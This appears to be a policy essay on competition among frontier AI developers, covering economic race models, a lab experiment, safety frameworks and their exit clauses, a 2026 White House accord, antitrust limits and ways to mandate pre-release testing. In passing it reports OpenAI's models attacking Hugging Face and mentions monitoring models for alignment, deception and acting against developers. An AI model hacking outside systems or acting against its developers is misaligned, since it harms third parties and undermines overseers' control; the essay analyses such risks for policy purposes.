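*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

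When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This can happen in the two-lab example if an accident costs each lab 250 instead of 100. Cutting testing short still gains a lab 30 of the prize and now raises its expected accident costs by 25, so both labs do it. The total risk of 24% then costs each lab an expected 60, leaving it with 50 − 60 = −10. Both would be better off if neither had built anything. But if one lab quit while the other kept cutting its testing short, the quitter would still face a 12% risk and expect to lose 30, so each stays in the race to lose less.

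Executives who call AI dangerous while building it as fast as they can may therefore be neither hypocritical nor confused. They may also sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, including themselves, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in the same article. We can't infer from the model whether any particular executive thinks this way.

In these results, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above a critical level. With fewer firms, extra resources can lower the risk, because a firm can spend more on safety as well as on capability. If regulators capped computing power in that case, they could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. This possibility is worth taking seriously because only a few companies train frontier models, although nobody knows what the critical number is in practice.

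Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. This is more hopeful than the two-lab example, where a careful lab only loses. But rivals have to believe the commitment, and a firm can easily abandon a promise to test longer when a rival announces a launch.

### When fear of disaster holds both firms back

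In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government requiring it.

In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety, which could mean alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed $g$ that is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Racing means developing at speed 1, while pacing means staying level with safety at speed $g$, which carries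 no risk.

In the simplest case, the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant $\lambda$ whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than this difference, both do better by racing, and they can't sustain pacing.

Now suppose one firm will race whatever the other does. If the other slows down, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth, which is more than if both slowed down, because its rival keeps advancing. It will slow down only if $\lambda$ exceeds this higher cutoff. When $\lambda$ is between the two cutoffs, both firms racing and both firms slowing down are each stable outcomes. Both firms would rather slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

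With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=1/2$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is less than 2%, but the leader still races. If real developers are in this middle range, a government might not have to apply much pressure, since it would mainly need to convince each developer that the other will slow down.

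Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but it may not end the race. If the hazard rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide their internal models for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm can then build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. If the hazard is low, the firms race regardless of the delay. If it is high enough, they can keep pacing however long the delay is. At hazard levels in between, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short.

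A rule that only delayed release would lengthen the time a developer has a stronger AI system than its rivals know about. Under this model, that could make restraint harder to sustain. Requiring developers to disclose what their internal systems can do, at least to a regulator that informs the other developers, might avoid this problem.

### How much slower a common rule would be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the two forces. Gan models three labs going through a "takeoff period," which begins with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

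In Gan's baseline, racing labs finish the period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69. Gan assumed both the 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed, taking them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, then set the strength of competition in the model so that they would choose to. The model produces the 69 months from these inputs.

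To see what drives the labs, consider one more month of delay. It gives safety research time to reduce the danger, but it also postpones each lab's reward. Gan calls the smallest cut in hazard for which a lab will accept the delay its hurdle. For $N$ racing labs, the hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs and Gan's numbers, this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule only impatience remains, so the hurdle is 0.25%, and the labs accept far more delay.

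Gan then removes the forces one at a time.

| Situation | Research share of computing | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from putting Gan's research share into his formula for the length of the period.

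The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds will accept three times as much hazard for the same gain.

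This split depends heavily on the assumed 75% risk. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the externality explains more than half. The gap also shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to make labs race at least as hard as Gan assumed, even with no prize for coming first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be riskier, but they make it hard to be confident that the contest is the main cause.

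Developers move faster when racing than under a common rule at both 75% and 25%, but the length of the delay is less certain. A common rule that cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing almost stops that research, which governments may not find realistic. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best choice leaves a 47% risk of catastrophe.

One lab's restraint helps only modestly. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. This isn't negligible for one lab out of three, but the world is still in great danger, and the lab has given up much of its chance at the prize.

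If each lab publishes its capability findings immediately, labs also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. No lab can get ahead, so they stop racing. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry, so the lab takes the full hazard to the industry into account. Gan notes that in practice publication comes with delays, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings. Publishing how to build stronger AI systems would also help people who want to misuse them, a danger the model omits because it covers only loss of control over AI.

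Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast labs develop. It could still lower the risk. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would move more computing into capability research. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the probability would be about 4%. The model doesn't show how well the audits would work, but its results suggest that a duty to test can be worth having even if the race continues.

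### An experiment with people

All these models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied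 by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even in the 90% group, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins by half a step, for an expected score of about 99 points.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

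The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that participants copied their rivals. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high in one analysis and somewhat less than twice as high in more detailed ones. This resembles the two-lab example, in which each lab expects the other to cut testing, except that participants were reacting to a choice their rival had already made.

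The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Falling behind may well make people take more risks, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely significant in one detailed analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates pointed the other way, suggesting that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

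The experiment also can't show whether people take more risks when others bear some of the harm, because only the winner can suffer the setback. People playing for £2 may not behave like executives who work with colleagues and lawyers and have billions of dollars at stake.

### How well the models fit testing before release

Most of these models are about how fast firms develop AI, not how long they test it before release. The difference matters for policy because, in Gan's model, half the hazard at full speed comes from training stronger AI models, and delaying their release would not remove that half.

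*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release now or test for another period. Releasing first brings a larger market share, and it also reveals to both firms whether the technology is safe. If testing is accurate, both would gain by waiting, but the advantage of going first can lead both to release early. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it fears missing out if the other does.

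When testing is inaccurate and the firms' technologies are very similar, each firm may instead prefer to let the other release first and learn from its accidents. Too few firms then release early, judged by their joint profits. So competition doesn't always push firms to release early, though a developer that waits is still using the public to test its rival's product. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which a developer can't do with an open-weight model.

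The race models assume that coming first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader and often do better. They also point out that AI development may have no finish line, so that companies compete to stay ahead instead of winning once. The 2026 release dates look more like this ongoing competition. Mythos 5.1 came out only two days before GPT-6 Astra, and a two-day lead can't be worth 30% of the market for long.

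However, a single developer that tested for 60 extra days would lose much more than two days. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, so such a developer would have been almost a full generation behind most of the time. If every developer had to wait 60 days, their ranking would stay the same.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that a disaster hurts all firms, and firms in it hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits. But many harms fall mainly on others. If criminals use an AI model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most, and the developer may lose little. Firms would then behave as if the hazard were low, in which case Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that they race. Mutual restraint therefore seems least likely to protect outsiders when the externality is largest.

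Another assumption in the models is that safety work slows development. This is least true of automated tests, which developers can finish sooner by using more computing power, so competing developers are likely to cut mostly slower work, such as repairing safeguards.

Competition for customers can also raise safety, because testing can make a model better. A developer that finds out its model gives wrong refund advice can fix it before customers notice, and may win business by doing so. In the two-lab example, suppose customers like the well-tested model enough that the hasty lab takes only 55 of the prize instead of 80. Cutting testing short then gains a lab 5 but loses it 10, so both test for a long time without any law. The same is true whenever the hasty lab's share is below 60.

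But it works only for faults that customers notice and care about. Most customers will never ask a model for help with a biological weapon, so another month spent testing whether it would give that help doesn't make the product better for them. The hasty lab still gets its 80 when it skips tests like these.

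## How far customers, reputation and company promises push the other way

Many of a developer's customers are companies that build its model into their own products, and they can lose money when it makes mistakes. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveler wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose the traveler's business or have to pay a fine. The agency would pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the developer can earn money by making its model safer.

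### What business customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the travel agencies to introduce a mathematical model of this market. One developer sells several competing firms access to its AI model. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and decides how much to sell. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay a higher fee for an AI model that saves them money.

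Tsoy measures safety spending in training examples. Firm $i$'s cost for each unit it sells is

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples the developer uses (plus one, for the safety the model starts with), and $k_i$ is the number the firm adds. $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ is the extra cost of accidents when nobody has done additional training. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because general examples help a firm less than its own do, and $\beta$ is how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

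Each firm adds examples until the total in brackets reaches

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of an example and $A$ is how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. If the developer has already done that much, the firm adds nothing.

Competition makes $A$ larger than it would be if the firms cared about their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The industry therefore gains less than the firm does. If $\beta$ is 1 and the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each of two firms aims for about 1.3 times as much safety training as would maximize their joint profit. With five firms, it is 1.9 times as much. The chance to take business from rivals also leads the two labs in the earlier example to cut testing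 short. It has the opposite effect here because a travel agency with an unsafe chatbot pays for the accidents itself.

More competition can still reduce safety. In a market of fixed size, each of five firms sells less than each of two would, so it earns less from any improvement. With the same numbers, each aims for about 20% less safety training than it would with a single rival. But the developer's own work benefits every customer, so it has more reason to invest when it has many. Tsoy finds that total safety training can therefore fall as the first few competitors enter and rise again once there are enough.

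The developer may also do too little, because it has to bargain with its customers and can't collect the full value of its work. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the developer charges by subscription, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The developer then trains on a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry as a whole, as long as firms would add some of their own either way. Each firm makes up the difference, so the finished products are no less safe, but the firms all repeat work that the developer could have done once.

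If the government pays part of the developer's safety costs while firms are still adding their own training, the developer does more, the firms do less, and the products end up only as safe as before. A subsidy to the firms would make the products safer. If the firms have stopped adding training, only a subsidy to the developer helps. Fines for accidents raise $b$ and so increase safety without costing the government money, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption. A legal minimum for safety changes nothing if firms would have exceeded it without the law. A stricter minimum raises safety until firms stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

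Tsoy's model is good evidence that developers have some incentive to make AI models safer, but much weaker evidence that they will test for longer before release. In Tsoy's model, no developer can gain by releasing first, and developers can improve safety without waiting, by buying more training data. The firms buying the AI also know how often it will cause accidents, whereas a real travel agency would have to rely on the developer's system card and its own trials.

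The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, as Tsoy acknowledges, and harm to other people affects a firm's choices only if it leads to fines or a worse reputation. So the model gives no reason to think that travel agencies would pay for tests of whether a chatbot could help make a biological weapon.

### What investors and reputation add

Investors could punish a careless developer even for dangers that its customers ignore, but the evidence from September 2026 doesn't suggest that they put much pressure on developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors at a valuation of about 1.4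 trillion, two months after its models attacked Hugging Face.

These prices may well include a discount for the risk of disaster. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so even a price that fully reflected the danger to the company would leave out most of the danger to everyone else.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to think that shareholders could make caution harder. According to Basu, he said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." The company had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A day later it announced several new products, including a personal assistant meant to work more independently. The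 breach probably made OpenAI more careful with some models, but it did not stop the company from competing.

A bad reputation can also lead to lawsuits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

### Two developers that held something back

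In April 2026, Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, because of the model's hacking skills. Its announcement of the partner program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In return, Anthropic got large technology companies to use the model to find and fix flaws, and they would pay five times the price of its best public model once the free use ran out. It also got a great deal of publicity for holding back a model as too dangerous to sell.

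Commercial motives could explain much of Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to a few partners. If criminals had used the model to break into browsers and operating systems, the victims would have included Anthropic's own customers, and investigators might have traced the attacks back to the model. A very large model is also expensive to run, so Anthropic may have given up less profit than it seems by restricting access. But its safety policy did not require the restriction, and a company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue could have sold the model with weaker filters. Outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic acted out of conscience rather than prudence.

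Anthropic lost these sales for about two months at most, since it had released Fable 5 to the public by June 12. Its own staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. By holding back, Anthropic protected outsiders from one dangerous skill while it worked on filters, and it may have lost little ground in the race to build the next model.

The Chinese company Moonshot instead gave up some of its model's ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A filter would have been little use because Moonshot planned an open-weight release. Users can train the missing knowledge back in, but that takes data and skill.

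The sacrifice was small, since even the weakened version was far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33%. Nor did the loss noticeably hurt the model's standing. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index of general capability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most customers don't buy a model to attack computers, so removing some of that skill was unlikely to drive many of them away. Moonshot might also have hoped to avoid trouble with governments. It is harder to say whether it would have accepted a similar loss in ordinary programming, where customers would notice.

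Both companies acted against hacking, a danger they could measure and that had already caused public incidents, but neither did so by testing for longer. Customers and reputation seem to give developers some reason to act on a danger they have found, but less reason to spend another month looking for one.

### Promises and their exit clauses

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its AI systems before release. The commitments were voluntary and set no minimum length of time for testing.

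At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what risks they test for and what they do when a test finds danger. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR.

In these frameworks, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's framework rates a model as "High" risk if it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the company must then have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's framework has similar levels for misuse, for automating AI research, and for models that act against their developers' wishes. METR found that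 eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting development.

Most company promises about testing specify when or how often the developer will test, but a developer could keep such a promise and still give its testers only three days.

The three leading developers have each made some of their promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk AI system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of May 2025, said in a footnote that in the same situation "we might decide to lower the Required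 Safeguards." Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the promise to stop on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training models while competitors went ahead. The company still said it would delay development if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk, such as the one it published in August, so it now discloses more about the danger.

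Some changes loosened the rules, but the third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

There is a reasonable case for the exit clauses. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one protects few people and loses customers to the less careful company. A promise to be careful as long as others are may also be easier to keep than an unconditional one, and when companies compete repeatedly, it gives rivals a reason to be careful too.

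But such a clause takes effect when competition is fiercest. In the two-lab example, each lab could promise to test for a long time if the other does. Both could then cut their testing short without breaking the promise, since neither has seen the other go first. Each developer also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, mostly from what the rival chooses to publish. OpenAI's extra conditions make its clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

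A law can require a developer to keep its promises without specifying what it should promise. According to METR, California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. That gives developers a reason to take their frameworks seriously, but perhaps also to make them less demanding.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) made a new set of promises on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord covers more than hypothetical systems that surpass humans.

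The industry largely wrote the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but their companies did not sign.

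*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each signatory should set up. The accord's original text had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to some dates, which the White House then published. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

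| Layer | What the company should do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
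| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies had to police themselves. The accord doesn't set a minimum testing time, and a company can release a model before an auditor has looked at it. It also doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue.

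The deadlines are an improvement on a text that had none, and three months from signing to hiring an auditor is quick. But the companies have until a month after the hiring deadline to put in place the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check, and they have set no date for the audits to finish. At the pace of recent releases, a model could easily be out of date before an audit lasting a few months is finished. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

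An audit could still help indirectly. If it finds that a company routinely ignores its testers, the board committee will hear this from someone other than the executives who set the release date. Independent directors also have less at stake in any particular launch than the executives do. Developers have had a lot of control over outside evaluators so far, so the effect will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

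Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the same university, was more positive and thinks the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' decisions. This is essentially the externality argument, and nothing in the accord makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders.

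The signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown earlier that month, described it as only "a start," according to Basu. Zuckerberg said much the same. The accord's text also leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

If every developer would rather test longer provided the others did too, they could agree to do so, but in the United States that agreement could be illegal. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement that does nothing but limit sales, without weighing its benefits. An agreement to hold back new models for 60 days would closely resemble that.

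Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense and held that anyone who thought competition was too dangerous in some industry should take the argument to Congress. Customers who win an antitrust case can also collect three times their losses, which could be a very large sum for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

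Any developer can decide on its own to test for longer, and the law leaves companies more room to cooperate in other ways. They can usually share test methods or warn each other about a flaw, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Courts would probably treat these meetings the same way if they covered only how to test, but discussing when to release would be riskier. The two topics are not always easy to separate, because a standard that requires a two-month trial with human experts also sets a minimum delay.

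Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because sharing a way to detect deception in models probably needs no waiver, while agreeing to pause probably does.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, and US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. So companies take less legal risk by calling for a law than by calling for everyone to slow down voluntarily.

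But even a weak lawsuit can make executives more careful about what they say, which could matter a good deal if Fudenberg and Koh are right. In the middle range of their model, two firms would both slow down if each expected the other to. The easiest way for a firm to create that expectation is to announce that it will slow down if its rival does, but antitrust lawyers would advise against such an announcement.

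The government has sent mixed signals about how much companies should worry about antitrust suits. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. The commission would look odd suing them over safety steps that its chairman helped to arrange. But his role doesn't exempt the companies from competition law, and it doesn't stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, Huang told reporters at the White House that developers were "moving together as one," according to Duball. He was talking about safety and innovation, but the phrase might also suggest the kind of coordination that antitrust law restricts.

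Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct than an exemption. Regulators could use it to tell developers which kinds of safety talks they would not challenge, but like the chairman's involvement, it would not stop customers from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could prevent those lawsuits, but companies might use it as cover for price agreements or for safety standards that mainly keep smaller competitors out.

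A legal duty to wait would avoid most of this problem, because developers wouldn't have to agree among themselves or trust each other to keep a promise.

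## Ways a law can require testing time, and what each costs

A government can require developers to wait before a release or to get permission first. It can also let them decide when to release and make them pay for the harm they cause. These options differ most in what happens when testers run out of time.

| Instrument | Who has to act | Trigger | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed testing window | The developer gives testers the model and waits | A planned release | The developer may release, whatever the tests found |
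| Review with a deadline | A government agency tests the model | The developer's submission | The developer may release, even if the agency hasn't finished |
| Licensing | An agency approves or refuses | The developer's application | The developer keeps waiting |
| Safety case | The developer argues that the model is safe enough, and an agency judges the argument | A planned release or another risky step | The developer keeps waiting |
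| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders test and watch throughout | The developer reaches a certain size or capability | There is no single deadline |
| Liability | Victims sue | An accident | The developer chooses how long to test |
| Subsidies | The government pays for tests | An application for money | The developer chooses how long to test |

### A fixed window

A fixed window is the easiest of these rules to enforce. An inspector only has to compare two dates, and no official has to judge whether a model is safe.

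A longer testing window lets testers rule out rarer faults. If they run 4,000 sessions a day for 30 days without seeing a particular fault, they can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 40,000 sessions. After 90 days without seeing it, they can be equally confident that it occurs less than once in 120,000. A US executive order in June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. The government reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

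A developer can obey such a rule and still prevent useful testing. It can give testers an early snapshot on the first day and keep changing the model until the last day, or limit testers to a few requests an hour. It could also release the model to a million people as a "preview" before the testing period ends. To prevent this, a law would have to start the testing period only when testers have something close to the final version, restart it after a major change, and define release by the number of users.

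Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, suggests another approach. A regulator could treat it as a violation if the outside evaluator didn't have enough time or access for a sound evaluation. This rule would suit different models better than a fixed number of days, but developers and regulators would argue about how much time is enough.

### A deadline for the reviewer

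In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency had enough experts and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the deadline rule would constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest.

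Suppose the agency can finish 10 reviews a year and developers release 15 models. Five then reach the public without a completed review. A developer that wanted to be among the five could submit its model in a busy month and answer the agency's questions slowly. Khan suggests giving a late agency a limited extension instead of allowing the release. The law could also pause the review deadline while the agency waits for answers.

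Congress once set a similar default for medicines. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The law had not required safety testing. A 1938 law required companies to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and let them start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day deadline each time. A less stubborn reviewer might have let it pass. The drug was still not on sale in the US in November 1961, when its German manufacturer withdrew it because it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

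Kelsey could not keep the drug out of the country entirely. The company had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and the tablets harmed at least 17 American children. An AI developer could similarly give a model to thousands of "trusted testers" while it waits to release it.

### Licensing

In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug, and to show that the drug is effective as well as safe. In a licensing system like this, a product stays off the market if the agency does nothing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly supported licensing for powerful frontier models, although OpenAI's 2026 blueprint leaves the release decision to developers.

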